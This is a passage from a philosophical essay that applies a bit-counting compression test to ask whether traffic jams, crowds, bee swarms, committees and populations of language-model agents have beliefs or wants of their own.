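The wish does better than the bit map because it specifies the direction, but without the speed we still have to choose between ten possible positions each second. If we add the speed, the predictions become as good as those of the wave description, but only because the wish now repeats that description. The compression gain is slightly negative. A different language wouldn't help much, because the description of the wish would still have to include the speed.

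The wave is a real pattern, because knowing its speed shortens the record of the jam's location from 940 bits to about 200. But this compression gives us no reason to think that the wave wants anything.

When the approaching traffic thins, the jam just shrinks at the rate the formula gives. Sugiyama and colleagues also point out that a jam's length doesn't affect its backward speed, so a jam that is about to disappear doesn't move any faster towards the oncoming cars. This behavior counts against the original objection's claim that the jam wants to survive and knows where its cars come from, which someone might think is a better choice than "wants to move upstream". That claim suggests that the jam would behave differently when its supply was threatened.

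Stern and colleagues' experiment provides another test. After a wave had formed, they switched one car to a different way of driving. In one version, the car tried to match the traffic's average speed and slowed down only when it got too close to the car ahead. This smoothed the traffic behind it, and the wave died away. An interpreter could say that the jam wanted to survive but didn't notice the threat or couldn't resist it, but either explanation makes the description longer. The car-following model needs only a different rule for one car, and work with such models had already suggested that a few controlled cars could stabilise traffic.

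The jam therefore fails for much the same reason as the wall-following triangle.

### What would show that a jam wanted something

The result could have been different if a jam had survived whenever the traffic thinned, but in a different way each time. One day it might have sped up towards the approaching cars, on another it might have spread into a busier lane, and on a third it might have stopped beside an on-ramp until the evening rush. If we could find no rule about drivers and densities that covered all three cases, "it does whatever will keep it supplied with cars" might be the shortest description.

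Real jams often stay near on-ramps because the cars entering there raise the density, so we don't need to mention what the jam wants. To find evidence of a belief, we could close the ramp somewhere out of sight. If the jam still moved to the ramp and stayed longer than the backlog of cars could explain, we could predict it more easily by saying that it expected cars to come.

We would have to check that the false belief belonged to the jam and not to its drivers. If a navigation app wrongly showed a clear road and sent hundreds of people into a jam, the jam would grow because of false information, but the drivers' mistake would completely explain its growth.

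It is hard to see how an ordinary jam could be mistaken about its supply of cars. Cars affect it only when they reach it, so we can't make it respond to cars that aren't there. It is easier to see how a plant could be mistaken. Dennett suggests, half seriously, that people in places with late spring storms should plant apple trees that are cautious about concluding that spring has come. A warm spell in February could fool a less cautious tree into blossoming too early. That still wouldn't show that the tree has beliefs, because the rule "it blossoms after enough warm days" may predict the mistake just as well. The case for beliefs would be stronger if the tree used several kinds of evidence about the season, each of which could mislead it in a different way.

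Dennett argues that very little about a thermostat makes its states beliefs about temperature, because the same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Extra senses and ways to act would tie it more closely to one job. A jam has no such senses or ways to act. Saying that its back edge believes cars are coming would add nothing to a description of the cars themselves.

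### The best case for the jam

A defender of the jam could point out that it lasts much longer than any car stays in it. On the Japanese track, the jam moved backwards at about 5.6 metres per second. If the stopped cars took up about six metres each, one left the front roughly every second, and the jam's five cars were all replaced in five to six seconds. The jam still kept its size and speed. People often say, similarly, that a company keeps its character while its staff come and go.

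The jam was also something that none of the drivers wanted. The researchers had asked them to keep moving at about 30 km/h. So we can't explain the jam by what each driver wanted, the way we can explain the crowd running from the rain.

Finally, jams that start in different ways can end up much the same. *Solvable Optimal Velocity Models and Asymptotic Trajectory* describes how the cars' movements in the optimal velocity model eventually settle into a single repeating cycle. This looks a little like an animal reaching its food by whatever route is available.

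But a candle flame has similar features. Gas passes through it in a moment while the flame keeps its shape, and it looks much the same whether we light it with a match or another candle. We don't have to suppose that it wants to keep burning. The resemblance to the animal is also misleading. A marble dropped into a bowl ends up at the bottom wherever it starts, because the same forces act on it every time. Likewise, the same equation takes the cars from many different starting positions to the same kind of jam. Bennett's unity condition requires more than this, since his animal gets food through movements that no single physical rule seems to cover.

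The drivers' wishes don't support treating the jam as an agent either. The rival description can include everything the drivers want, and it predicts the jam from their adjusting their speed too slowly. None of them intended the jam, but explaining it doesn't require another agent that did.

A believer has to last for some time, because a pattern that vanished at once would be no use for predicting anything. But flames and traffic jams also last while their parts are replaced, so the fact that a company survives the replacement of its staff is weak evidence that it believes anything.

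## Crowds, compared with swarms and committees

Crowds do many more things than traffic jams do. They gather, flee, applaud and disperse, and people often explain these actions by what the crowd wanted or believed. But physicists can predict how some crowds will move without considering what anyone in them thinks.

### Waves at the start of a marathon

Before a big marathon, runners wait in groups called corrals. A line of staff at the front of each corral repeatedly walks forward and stops, and the runners follow until they reach the starting line. Science News' *The physics of fluids explains how crowds of marathon runners move* reports that the physicists Nicolas Bain and Denis Bartolo filmed this at four races, two in Chicago and one each in Paris and Atlanta. The Chicago corral was 200 metres long and 20 metres wide, according to The London Economic.

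When the staff set off or stopped, the change of speed travelled back through the runners as a wave. CNRS's *A model for describing the hydrodynamics of crowds* (2019), a press release from the French national research centre, gives the wave's speed as a little over one metre per second, with little difference between races or countries. The back row of a 200-metre corral therefore set off about three minutes after the front row. Changes of direction died out within a few metres.

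Bain and Bartolo described the crowd as a liquid and made no assumptions about how individual runners behave. Their measurements in Chicago in 2016 helped them predict how thousands of runners would move in Paris the next year.

If we say instead that the crowd wants to keep up with the staff, we still can't predict when the back rows will move unless we add the speed of the wave. Attributing wishes to the jam fails for the same reason.

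A model of the individual runners works too. Jena and Mishra (2023), in *Polarised crowd in motion*, simulated races with 500 to 7,000 runners. A constant force drove each runner forward, a second force pushed runners apart when they got too close, and small random changes disturbed their movements. Waves travelled backwards through the simulated crowd at a constant speed with or without staff at the front, although they were weaker without staff.

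These descriptions depend on special conditions. The runners all face the same way and have agreed to walk when the staff walk. If someone shouted that there was a bomb under the starting line, describing the crowd as a liquid would be a poor way to predict how it moved next.

### Going round in circles

The San Fermín festival in Pamplona opens at noon on 6 July, when more than 5,000 people pack into a square about 50 metres long and 20 metres wide. For *Emergence of collective oscillations in massive human crowds*, Gu, Guiselin and colleagues (2025) filmed the crowd from nearby balconies in four different years. By noon the crowd averaged nearly six people per square metre, with as many as nine in places.

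About half an hour before the opening, the density passed a threshold of roughly four people per square metre. Groups of hundreds then began to move together in rough circles, each lasting about 18 seconds. No music or signal set this rhythm, and nobody seemed to be pushing on purpose. Clockwise and anticlockwise circles were equally common.

Gu and colleagues explain the movement with two equations:

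d**v**/d*t* = −γ**v** + **p** − *k***u**

d**p**/d*t* = −γₚ**p** + γₚβ**v** − α(**p** × **v**) × **p**.

**v** is the crowd's velocity, **u** is how far it has moved from its resting position, and **p** is the push from people's feet. In the first equation, friction slows the crowd, the push moves it, and the packed bodies and walls press it back towards its resting position. In the second, the push fades by itself, but the β term increases it in the direction the crowd is moving and the α term turns it away from that direction. Any movement dies out if β is small, but if β is large enough, the crowd keeps following a push that keeps turning away from it, so it moves in a circle.

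The equations also predict that a crowd in a narrower space will circle faster. After the opening, security staff divide the crowd in two, which reduces its width from 23 metres to 9 or 10. If the time for each circle is proportional to the width, it should fall from 18 seconds to about 8 at a width of 10 metres, and the measurements fit this rule well. We would not expect this from any wish we might naturally ascribe to the crowd.

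Gu and colleagues checked whether the circles have something to do with what people in Pamplona know about their festival. They analysed videos from the 2010 Love Parade in Duisburg, where a crush later killed 21 people, and found the same kind of circular movement. *When legs and bodies synchronize* (2026) describes a simulation in which the circles arise from how each person's legs and body move out of balance and back, although each simulated circle takes about 12 seconds.

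The people in the square are still thinking, and Gu and colleagues say that the push **p** reflects both physical and cognitive aspects of how the crowd interacts with the ground. But to predict the crowd's movement, we need only the strength and direction of the push, not the thoughts behind it.

### The red handkerchiefs

A few seconds before noon, everyone in the square stops moving and raises a red handkerchief. The equations can't predict this, but it is easy to predict if you know that the locals are familiar with the custom, think it is almost noon and want to take part.

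Suppose we record, to the nearest second, when each of 5,000 people raises a handkerchief during the last minute before noon. A bit map of these times takes log₂ 60, or about 5.9, bits per person, for a total of about 29,500 bits. If knowing what people believe narrows each time to a four-second window, we need only 2 bits per person, or 10,000 bits. This cuts the total by about two-thirds but doesn't settle who has the belief.

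"Everyone there believes it is nearly noon" is about as short as "the crowd believes it is nearly noon", and both predict that the handkerchiefs will go up together. But the first description also helps with cases that the second doesn't cover. A tourist who has never heard of the custom will probably raise a handkerchief late, after seeing others do it. A local who is ill and watches the ceremony on television may raise one at home. As with the careful driver who changes vehicles, it is better to ascribe the beliefs to the individuals, since they keep them when they are somewhere else.

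Searle's people running from the rain are a similar case. He contrasted them with dancers who make the same movements as part of an outdoor ballet. Each person caught in the rain intends to reach the shelter, and would have that intention whatever the others did, whereas the dancers intend to perform together. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, compares people running from a storm with chimpanzees hunting monkeys, as the psychologist Michael Tomasello describes them. The chimpanzees spread out around their prey as if they had a plan, but each wants the monkey for itself, and they fight over it once one catches it.

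An interpreter can usually tell the two groups in the park apart by changing the conditions. If the rain stops halfway, the people running from it will slow down and the dancers will carry on. But we don't need to attribute a belief to either group as a whole. Each dancer knows the choreography and expects the others to follow it, which is enough to predict what the dancers will do.

### A sign that says "Free Lunch"

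Dennett's example of a "Free Lunch" sign shows why we can't leave out the members' beliefs too. The sign attracts only people who can read it, so we can't explain its effect by the shapes of its letters. "Almuerzo gratis" looks different but would attract Spanish speakers for the same reason, while "Tree Lunch" differs by one letter and would attract hardly anyone.

Suppose 1,000 people walk past the sign and 200 go in. If we know nothing about them, recording who went in takes 1,000 × H(0.2), or 722 bits. Now suppose we know which 400 can read English, and all 200 who went in were among them. We then need 400 × H(0.5), or 400 bits, so we save 322.

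This saving doesn't yet require beliefs, because "half of the people who read English go in" predicts just as well. But that rule would need a new clause if we changed the sign to Spanish, another if we announced the lunch over a loudspeaker, and another if one customer told the next. "People who think there is a free lunch often go in" covers all of these cases. It also covers people who arrive after the food has run out, because they still believe the sign. Bennett asked for this kind of unity, and each passer-by has it.

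"The crowd believes that lunch is free" is a worse description, because we can use it to predict that some people will go in but not which ones. It also seems to imply that the 600 people who couldn't read the sign have a belief about lunch. To specify who went in, we have to describe the individuals. Even when people join a queue only because it is long, we can explain this by what each of them concludes from seeing the others.

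So only the distributive ascription passes the compression test here, because ascribing beliefs to the crowd's members saves bits and ascribing a further belief to the crowd itself saves no more.

### Does a crowd ever want something its members don't?

A crowd's members can also act deliberately while the crowd as a whole behaves like something without a mind. In a Mexican wave, spectators in one section of a stadium stand up, raise their arms and sit down, and then the next section does the same. *Crowd behaves as excitable media during Mexican wave* shows that models first developed for forest fires and waves in heart tissue also describe how the wave moves around the stands.

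Applause looks like a better case for a group goal. After a good concert, an audience that has been clapping at random sometimes falls into a shared rhythm with nobody conducting. A desire to clap in time wouldn't fully account for the audience's behavior, because the rhythm may break down and return, as *Collective Information Processing and Pattern Formation in swarms, flocks and crowds* (2010) explains. Clapping together makes less noise overall, so enthusiastic clappers may speed up to make more. Beyond a certain speed they can't stay in time, and the rhythm disappears until people slow down again.

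"The audience wants to clap in time" doesn't predict these breakdowns. We could add that the audience also wants to be loud, but "people in the audience want to clap in time and be loud" is about as short and makes the same predictions, so describing the group as wanting these things has no advantage.

For each of these crowds, either a physical description or a description of the members works at least as well as attributing a belief to the crowd. So crowds don't count as believers, although their members do. This conclusion is less certain than the one about jams, because researchers have measured only a few of the things crowds do. A crowd might pass the compression test if it kept pursuing the same end by different means and we couldn't predict this from what its members wanted, but a group like that would already be more organised than most crowds.

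### Taking the intentional stance towards networks

In *Emergence in Social Networks* (2007), Louçã, Symons and colleagues tried to take the intentional stance towards groups whose members communicate by phone and internet. They argue that natural selection has made people good at predicting other animals but not these new kinds of groups, so we need computers to help.

They simulate a group whose members can communicate only in certain ways, and look for a characteristic pattern in the group's behaviour, which they call an "emergent fingerprint". They then propose to look for the same pattern in large, noisy records of real behaviour. If they found it, they would take it as a sign that the real group is organised like the simulated one.

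They began with two species of cicada, one that sings continuously and one that sings in pulses. In the simulation, the males stay in place and sing, while the females move towards songs they take to be from their own species. The females found suitable males most reliably when they used both the rhythm and the pitch of the song.

The fingerprints may well be real patterns, but it is less clear that they have anything to do with a group's beliefs, because the simulation that produces them contains only individuals following rules. If the real data show the same fingerprint, those rules are likely to be the best rival description.

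The method also deliberately uses only who is connected to whom, not what their messages say. This makes it hard to find out what a group believes. Louçã and colleagues mention 500 shoppers in the Chinese city of Guangzhou who agreed online to arrive at an electronics shop together, and left with discounts of 10 to 30%. The same people, connected in the same way, could have agreed to go to a different shop or to a demonstration. Reading the messages helps far more in predicting where they will go, and once we have read them, we know what each shopper intends.

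### Between a crowd and an agent

The shoppers did something together that none of them could have done alone, so they were more than people who happened to want the same thing. In *Joint Mental States and Quasi-Agential Groups* (2016), Luke Roelofs proposed that such groups can exist between ordinary crowds and full group agents, and called them "quasi-agential" because they resemble agents in some ways without meeting all the requirements.

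On his account, people jointly believe something if all or most of them believe it individually and they are disposed to act on it together. That means they would form a joint intention whenever they jointly want something they can't get alone and the belief shows them how to get it. He defines joint desire in a parallel way. The two definitions refer to each other, but he thinks individual beliefs and desires depend on each other just as much.

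He gives the name "corporality" to whatever makes people able to act as a body in this way, and works out what it involves by asking how they might fail:

- **They may not know what the others think.** Five soldiers have each discovered a weak spot in an enemy bunker, but have lost contact with each other. None expects support, so nobody attacks.
- **They may be unable to agree on a method.** Two people want to meet but can't settle on a place.
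- **They may not be willing to do their share.** Everyone wants the result, but each would rather leave the work to the others.

Suppose we change Searle's example so that the only shelter in the park is a tarpaulin that takes twenty people to lift. Twenty strangers who all want to stay dry might get wet because each is waiting for somebody else to start. Twenty friends who talk freely and trust each other would probably lift it. Knowing what each person wants isn't enough to predict which group will stay dry.

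Roelofs has therefore found something that a simple list of individual beliefs leaves out. But the rival description in the compression test can also include what the members believe about each other, how they communicate and whether they are willing to help. "They jointly believe that the tarpaulin will keep them dry" is shorter only because "jointly" stands for this longer description. We have to state that description once, and can then use the word for any number of beliefs. In the rival description, we can likewise state once that these people share information and cooperate, without repeating it for each belief.

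His condition that most members must hold the belief also limits how much description a joint belief could save. A quasi-agential group never believes something that its members don't, so a summary of their beliefs, plus a description of how they work together, should predict everything that the joint belief would. A group has a better chance of passing the compression test if it reaches conclusions its members haven't reached.

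### A honeybee swarm chooses a home

When a honeybee colony becomes crowded, thousands of bees leave with the old queen and settle in a cluster, often on a branch. A few hundred scouts from the cluster search for a hollow tree or another cavity to live in. The American biologist Thomas Seeley and his colleagues have studied how the scouts choose a site.

A scout that finds a promising site returns to the cluster and does a waggle dance that indicates the site's direction and distance. The better the site, the longer she dances. Other scouts follow the dance, inspect the site and may dance for it too. Once enough scouts have gathered at one site, they return to prepare the rest of the swarm for flight, and the bees set off.

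In one experiment, Seeley and Susannah Buhrman offered swarms five nest boxes, one very good and four merely acceptable. The swarms chose the best box in four out of five trials. Few scouts visit more than one site, so it may be that no bee compared all the boxes. If anything believes that the chosen box is the best of the five, it seems to be the swarm.

But five trials are a short record. Naming one of five boxes takes 2.3 bits, or 11.6 bits for all five trials. If we predict the best box with 80% confidence and divide the rest equally among the others, each correct prediction takes 0.3 bits and each wrong one 4.3, so four correct predictions and one wrong one take 5.6 bits. This saves 6 bits, but stating even a simple goal would take more than that. After a hundred such choices with the same success rate, the saving would be about 120 bits.

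In the experiment, the best box was also the largest, so "the swarm goes to the largest box" predicts the choices just as well as a description that gives the swarm a goal. Swarms' choices also depend on other things, such as the size of the entrance and its height above the ground, so a more general rule would have to list them. "The swarm wants a home where it can survive the winter" might be shorter, since someone who knows enough about bees could work out that they need space for honey and an entrance they can defend. The goal does seem to shorten the description here, although a biologist could reply that "the swarm chooses the kind of site that natural selection has favoured" is about as short.

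The most informative rival description is of how the scouts influence each other. Scouts recruit other scouts, but they also sometimes give a dancing scout a stop signal, a butt with the head and a short beep that makes her more likely to stop. In 2012 Seeley and colleagues offered swarms two identical boxes and marked the visitors to each with a different colour of paint. Dancers received most of their stop signals from scouts that had visited the other box. A mathematical model showed that support for two equally good sites could remain evenly balanced without these signals, whereas with them one site soon gets ahead.

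The model of recruitment and stop signals takes longer to state than "the swarm wants the best home it has found", but it can also predict how long a decision will take, how a tie will end, and when an excellent site found late may lose to a mediocre one found early. The goal may give the shorter description if we record only which site the swarm chooses. If we also record the dances and the time each decision takes, the model will probably give the shorter one, because the goal predicts almost nothing about them.

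Seeley and colleagues noted that stop signals work much like the inhibition between groups of neurons in models of how brains make decisions. But a few equations describe the swarm's decision well, while nobody can predict what a person will do next week from a short description of their neurons, so the similarity doesn't mean that a model of neurons would make our own beliefs redundant too. A person's beliefs also help to predict a vast range of actions, not just one kind of decision like choosing a nest. The swarm has a better claim to beliefs than a crowd, but whether it passes the compression test depends too much on what we choose to record.

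### Three judges and a sentence

A committee can also reach a conclusion that most of its members reject. Roelofs mentions a court that punishes a defendant harshly because it believes he committed the crime and wants to punish such crimes harshly, even though most of its judges don't have both attitudes. This can happen with three judges who agree that a harsh sentence is right only if the defendant committed the crime and such crimes should be punished harshly.

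| | Did he do it? | Does this crime deserve a harsh sentence? | Should he get a harsh sentence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority answers contradict each other, although each judge's own answers are consistent. If the court votes on the first two questions and accepts the conclusion that follows, it imposes a harsh sentence that two of the three judges oppose. The earlier tenure committee had the same structure, but here we assume that the judges vote honestly and ask how many bits we would save by attributing a belief to the court.

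Suppose the judges answer the first two questions independently, and each answer is as likely to be yes as no. The three judges can then give 4³ = 64 equally likely combinations of answers. The conflict arises only if one judge says yes to both questions, one says yes only to the first and one says yes only to the second. There are six ways to assign these answers to the judges, so the conflict arises in 6 of the 64 combinations, or about 9%.

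Suppose we know how each judge voted in a hundred cases and want to record the sentences. "The court does what most of its judges think about the sentence" is wrong in about nine of them, and listing those exceptions takes 100 × H(0.09), or about 45 bits. "The court believes whatever most judges believe about each question, and acts on what follows" gets every case right, so it saves the 45 bits. The simplest summary of the members' views fails here, but it did not fail for any of our crowds.

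But the rival description can include the court's voting rule, and then the compression gain is roughly zero. Spiegel similarly argues that group behaviour results from combining individuals' intentions by some rule, so we don't need to add a collective agent.

The court would have a better claim if no single rule described how it stayed consistent. Suppose it sometimes changed its view of the facts to fit the sentence, sometimes changed the sentence to fit the facts, and sometimes overturned an earlier decision. Suppose it also kept doing this as new judges replaced old ones. "It makes its views fit together somehow" might then be a shorter description than any list of procedures, much as "it will go after that rabbit somehow" was for Bennett's animal.

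A sceptic could still reply that each judge wants the court's record to be consistent and will adjust it until it is. This explanation mentions the court's views only as something the judges care about, and people can care about things that don't exist. To rule it out, we would need cases in which the court corrected an inconsistency that no judge had noticed or wanted to correct. That is hard to imagine in a court of three, where somebody has to write the judgment. In a large organisation, many offices could each correct a small error without anyone seeing the whole, so the case for group beliefs may be stronger there.

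### Two committees with the same members

Even if a committee passed the test, interpretivists would still face Strohmaier's objection about committees that share all their members. In his coin-toss version, the same five people make up a teaching committee and a public engagement committee. Under an odd university rule, each committee can dissolve itself or the other simply by intending to.

In Strohmaier's example, two committees hold a joint meeting, where one member announces that a coin toss will decide what the committees intend. If it lands heads, each will intend to end its own tenure, and if it lands tails, each will intend to end the other's. The coin lands heads and both committees cease to exist at once, as they would have if it had landed tails. Yet the members know that each committee intended to dissolve itself. The two outcomes differ in the committees' intentions, not their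 beliefs, but one could try to construct a similar case for beliefs.

He considers four replies:

1. **There is really only one committee.** He answers that the two have different duties, and one thing can't differ from itself.
2. **There is no fact about which committee intended what.** He answers that all the members would give the same account of the meeting.
3. **Neither committee had any intentions.** He answers that if ordinary committees like these don't qualify, interpretivists will be left with too few group agents.
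4. **The discussion at the meeting counts as outward behaviour.** He answers that interpretivism would then hardly differ from functionalism, which looks at internal states. An interpretivist about persons couldn't count the activity of neurons as behaviour either.

Counting bits gives interpretivists a better reason for the third reply, though it can't tell us which committee intended what. In a footnote, Strohmaier says that interpretivists might require an ascription to predict more than other available approaches do, and that he left this requirement out to keep their principle simple. If we restore it, the committees' intentions add nothing in this episode, because we can already predict from the five members' agreement that both committees will end, whichever way the coin lands.

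This doesn't show that committees never have attitudes. A committee could still have beliefs that save bits in describing several years of its decisions, even if it had no intention of its own in its last second. The five members know how the coin landed and what they had agreed it would mean, though they would no doubt describe this as knowing what each committee intended. An interpreter can ascribe all of that knowledge to the members themselves.

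## Loosely coupled AI agents

An AI agent is a program that lets a language model decide what to do next, such as which message to send or which file to open. People now run thousands of agents at once, and when many do the same thing, observers are tempted to say that the swarm wanted it. Such groups are easier to study than human crowds because a computer can log every message and action. Unlike the people in a crowd, the agents are often copies of each other.

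How plausible a group belief is depends partly on how much the agents affect one another, or how strongly they are *coupled*. We can measure this in bits. Suppose we want to record an agent's next action, and we already know its own past actions and the inputs that all the agents share. The coupling is the number of bits we save, on average, by also learning what the other agents did:

coupling = H(next action | own past, common inputs) − H(next action | own past, common inputs, others' past).

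Here H is the average number of bits needed to record the action, given what follows the bar. The coupling is zero for copies that never interact. It is usually higher for agents that exchange messages, and it can be higher still for agents that share a memory or a plan, since one note may change what all of them do. The formula includes common inputs because a thousand agents that read the same news will write about the same things without influencing each other.

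### A thousand copies of one model

Suppose we give 1,000 copies of a language model the same prompt, asking whether a company should cut its prices, and 950 answer yes. A bit map of the answers takes 1,000 bits. Describing the population as believing that the company should cut its prices, with 5% dissenting, reduces this to about 286 bits, which looks like strong evidence for a group belief.

But "this model answers yes to this prompt 95% of the time" compresses the population just as much. We have in effect asked one respondent the same question a thousand times. We can call this the shared-model rival, on which the agents are many copies of one model with similar prompts. Since this rival already compresses the population, the agents' similarity is no evidence that they have a belief as a group. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*,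 argue similarly that cloned or perfectly synchronised parts can provide only redundant information, which we could get from any one of them.

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024, later published in *Science Advances*) gives a real example. When agents playing a coordination game could choose any letter of the alphabet, the whole population always settled on "A". The individual agents overwhelmingly preferred "A" before the first round, so this result alone doesn't show that the population had agreed on it.

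It is less obvious whether the shared-model rival has to include the model itself. Llama-2-70b, one of the models in that experiment, has 70 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each in the version the researchers ran. That makes 280 billion bits, far more than any log of the agents' letters. If we counted these bits, the rival would be longer than almost any alternative description.

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and the computer then picks a word at random according to those probabilities. Someone with the model and an agent's complete input can therefore calculate exactly how likely each of the agent's actions was. If the compression test doesn't count the size of the model, no other description based on the same input can do better on average, so attributing a belief to the group could only have the advantage of being quicker to use. Dennett's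 Game of Life example raised the same problem, because the rule for the cells already reproduced everything in the game.

Rerunning an AI agent's model predicts its behavior better than any file we have predicts a person's. To treat AI agents as we treat people, we should describe them with short summaries of their habits, goals and beliefs, and report separately how well a full rerun of the model would predict their behavior.

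### Ten agents and a hidden number

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) asked when a group of AI agents is more than a collection of individuals. In his experiment, ten agents each guessed a whole number from 0 to 50, and their guesses had to add up to a hidden number. The agents couldn't communicate and didn't know how many others were playing. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

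Identical agents usually get stuck in this game. Suppose the hidden number is 137 and every agent halves the remaining range each time. They all guess 25, then 12, 18, 15, 13 and 14, which gives totals of 250, 120, 180, 150, 130 and 140. They then have no whole number left to try between 13 and 14. The group could reach 137 if seven agents guessed 14 and the other three guessed 13, but to do that they have to start behaving differently from each other.

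Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents, using OpenAI's model, in each of three conditions. In the first, the agents received only the instructions for the game. In the second, each agent also received a persona, such as a Serbian engineer in Berlin who likes classical music. In the third, each agent received a persona and an instruction to think about what the others might guess.

He looked for synergy, which is information that several agents provide only together. Imagine two agents who each choose heads or tails at random, and a light that comes on if their choices differ. Knowing one choice tells us nothing about the light, but knowing both settles whether it is on, so the pair provides 1 bit of synergy. In general, for two agents X₁ and X₂ and an outcome Y,

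I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic information,

where I is the number of bits we save in recording Y if we know what the agents did. One of Riedl's tests applies this idea to the whole group:

S = I(V*ₜ*; V*ₜ*₊₁) − Σ*ₖ* I(X*ₖ,ₜ*; V*ₜ*₊₁).

V*ₜ* is the group's error in round *t*, and X*ₖ,ₜ* is how far agent *k*'s guess was from an equal share of the hidden number. If S is positive, the group's error predicts its next error better than the individual guesses do, even when we add up the information from each guess.

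S was positive on average in all three conditions after corrections for chance and for trends over time, but the effect was small. Only about 3.5% of the groups showed a significant effect individually at the 5% level, and the evidence was strong only when Riedl combined all the groups.

A second test looked for synergy in pairs of agents and gave less stable results. It was significant in 37% of the groups with plain instructions, 44% of those with personas and 18% of those told to think about the others. But when Riedl sorted the guesses into three ranges instead of two and subtracted what simple range-halving agents would do, only the groups told to think about the others passed. He regards this as the stricter test, but a result that changes with the number of ranges is weak evidence of which groups are integrated.

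Success rates didn't differ significantly between the conditions either. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, although groups with more of both did better.

Even a large and stable synergy wouldn't show that a group has beliefs. The light has a full bit of synergy, yet the rule "it comes on if the choices differ" describes it completely. Riedl and Rosas report synergy between attention heads, which are small components inside a single language model, and nobody thinks each pair has a belief. Riedl also warns against treating synergy as a sign of sophisticated cognition.

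The formula for S also compares the group with a weak alternative, one that treats each agent separately and leaves out how the agents respond to each other. In this game, they all respond to the same announcement about the total. Riedl found that in the third condition, three agents together predicted the group's next error, but barely better than the best pair among them. He explains that the agents adjust to the group's result and can't form closer ties with particular partners.

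The natural description of the group in the third condition is "the group wants to reach the number and divides up the work". The best rival is probably "each agent wants the group to reach the number, tends to guess high or low, and adjusts to the announcement and to what it expects the others to do". Much of this rival description is already in the prompt, which tells every agent that its goal is to help the group reach the number. Riedl didn't compare the two descriptions, but he has published his code, so anyone could rerun the games and count the bits each description needs.

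### Agreeing on a name

The agents in Ashery and colleagues' main experiments interacted by playing a game in pairs. A program repeatedly picked two of the 24 agents at random, and each chose a letter from a list of ten. If the letters matched, both gained 100 points, and otherwise both lost 50. Each agent could see the results of its last five games, but its prompt didn't mention a larger population. With three of the four models, all the agents were using the same letter by about the fifteenth round.

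In a simpler version with only the letters Q and M, the agents showed no clear preference at first. For example, copies of Llama-3.1-70B chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 first moves. Yet the populations settled on M more often than on Q. Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias and say that it isn't easy to deduce from isolated agents. This result is the best evidence so far that a population of AI agents can have a preference its members lack.

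The researchers published how often an agent chose each letter after each likely history, so we can test "the population prefers M" against a rival description. In its second game, an agent almost always chose the letter its first partner had chosen. So the rival can be a single rule, "each agent says what its last partner said", or a longer list of the probability of each letter after each history.

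The table gives the average number of bits per choice, with all possible histories weighted equally, as in the published averages. It excludes the bits needed to state each description.

| Description | First game | Second game | Third game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The population prefers M" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| "Each agent says what its last partner said" | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| Probabilities for each history | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.34 |

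By the third game the population chose M 56.3% of the time, but using that frequency to encode the choices saves only about 0.01 bits per choice. The rule about partners is about as short to state and saves 0.48 bits per choice. Listing the eight probabilities saves even more, and within a few hundred choices this offsets the bits needed to list them.

These figures also show how strong the coupling is. In the second game, an agent's own first choice barely helps predict its next one, which takes about 1 bit to encode. If we also know its partner's choice, that falls to 0.11 bits, so the coupling is about 0.89 bits.

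The collective bias does come from the individual agents, though not from agents with an empty memory. An agent that chose M, failed to match, switched to Q and failed again went back to M 85% of the time. An agent with the mirror-image history, starting with Q, went back to Q only 45% of the time. Each agent therefore has a bias that appears only after certain experiences, which it has while playing the games.

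Once every agent uses the name M, "the name here is M" predicts their choices as well as any rule about memory, and it is shorter. This convention is a real pattern, but we can describe it without saying that the population believes or wants anything, just as we can say that people in a country drive on the left.

The rule about individual agents is also more useful when something disturbs the convention. Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the other letter. The share of these agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from about 2% of the population (one agent out of 48) with one model to 67% with another. Populations of Llama-3.1-70B abandoned the weaker letter without any such agents. If we knew only that the population believed the name was Q, we couldn't predict which of these would happen.

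Some critics object that the results are "observationally equivalent to data leakage", meaning that the models may be reproducing what they learned about such games in training. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) disputes this and mentions further work on how populations of language models differ from single ones. Who is right makes little difference to the compression test. If the critics are right, the agents agree partly because they learned from the same texts, which is another version of the shared-model rival.

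A complete count would need the full game logs, including who met whom. But the published figures are enough to show that in the early games, when the convention is forming, the population's preference does much worse than a simple rule about its members.

### A social network for AI agents

Moltbook is an online forum where AI agents post, comment and vote. It opened in late January 2026 and became famous for agents that discussed their own consciousness and founded a lobster-themed religion. Meta bought it in March. According to *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026), an analysis by the Brazilian magazine Exame, the site listed 2.92 million registered agents at the start of October but had linked only 214,000 of them to a verified human owner.

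Some people said that Moltbook's agents had come to believe in something, which is a claim about a population. Much of the evidence was poor. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) reports that Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute traced several of the most widely shared screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that never existed. The site's design also let people post in an agent's name.

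Even when an agent writes its own posts, its owner may have chosen its opinions. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes the text files in which owners set out an agent's beliefs, personality and posting habits. According to *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), earlier research found that an agent's behaviour depends mainly on one of these files and much less on how other agents react to it. So the best rival on Moltbook is a version of the shared-model rival in which many agents run on a few kinds of model, with different instructions from their owners.

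In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested whether the agents influence each other. They compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on another agent's post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. On average, the later posts were no closer in meaning to the post the agent had commented on than the earlier ones were, and the results were much the same for posts from the same day that the agent hadn't commented on. The agents also didn't move towards the kinds of post that had earned them the most votes any more than they would have if the votes had been shuffled at random.

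Li and colleagues found that the average meaning of a day's posts soon became almost constant, while individual posts remained very different from one another. An average of 10,000 independent posts varies only a hundredth as much as a single post, so we would expect it to be steady even if no agent ever read another's work. The constant average therefore doesn't show that the group has settled on an opinion.

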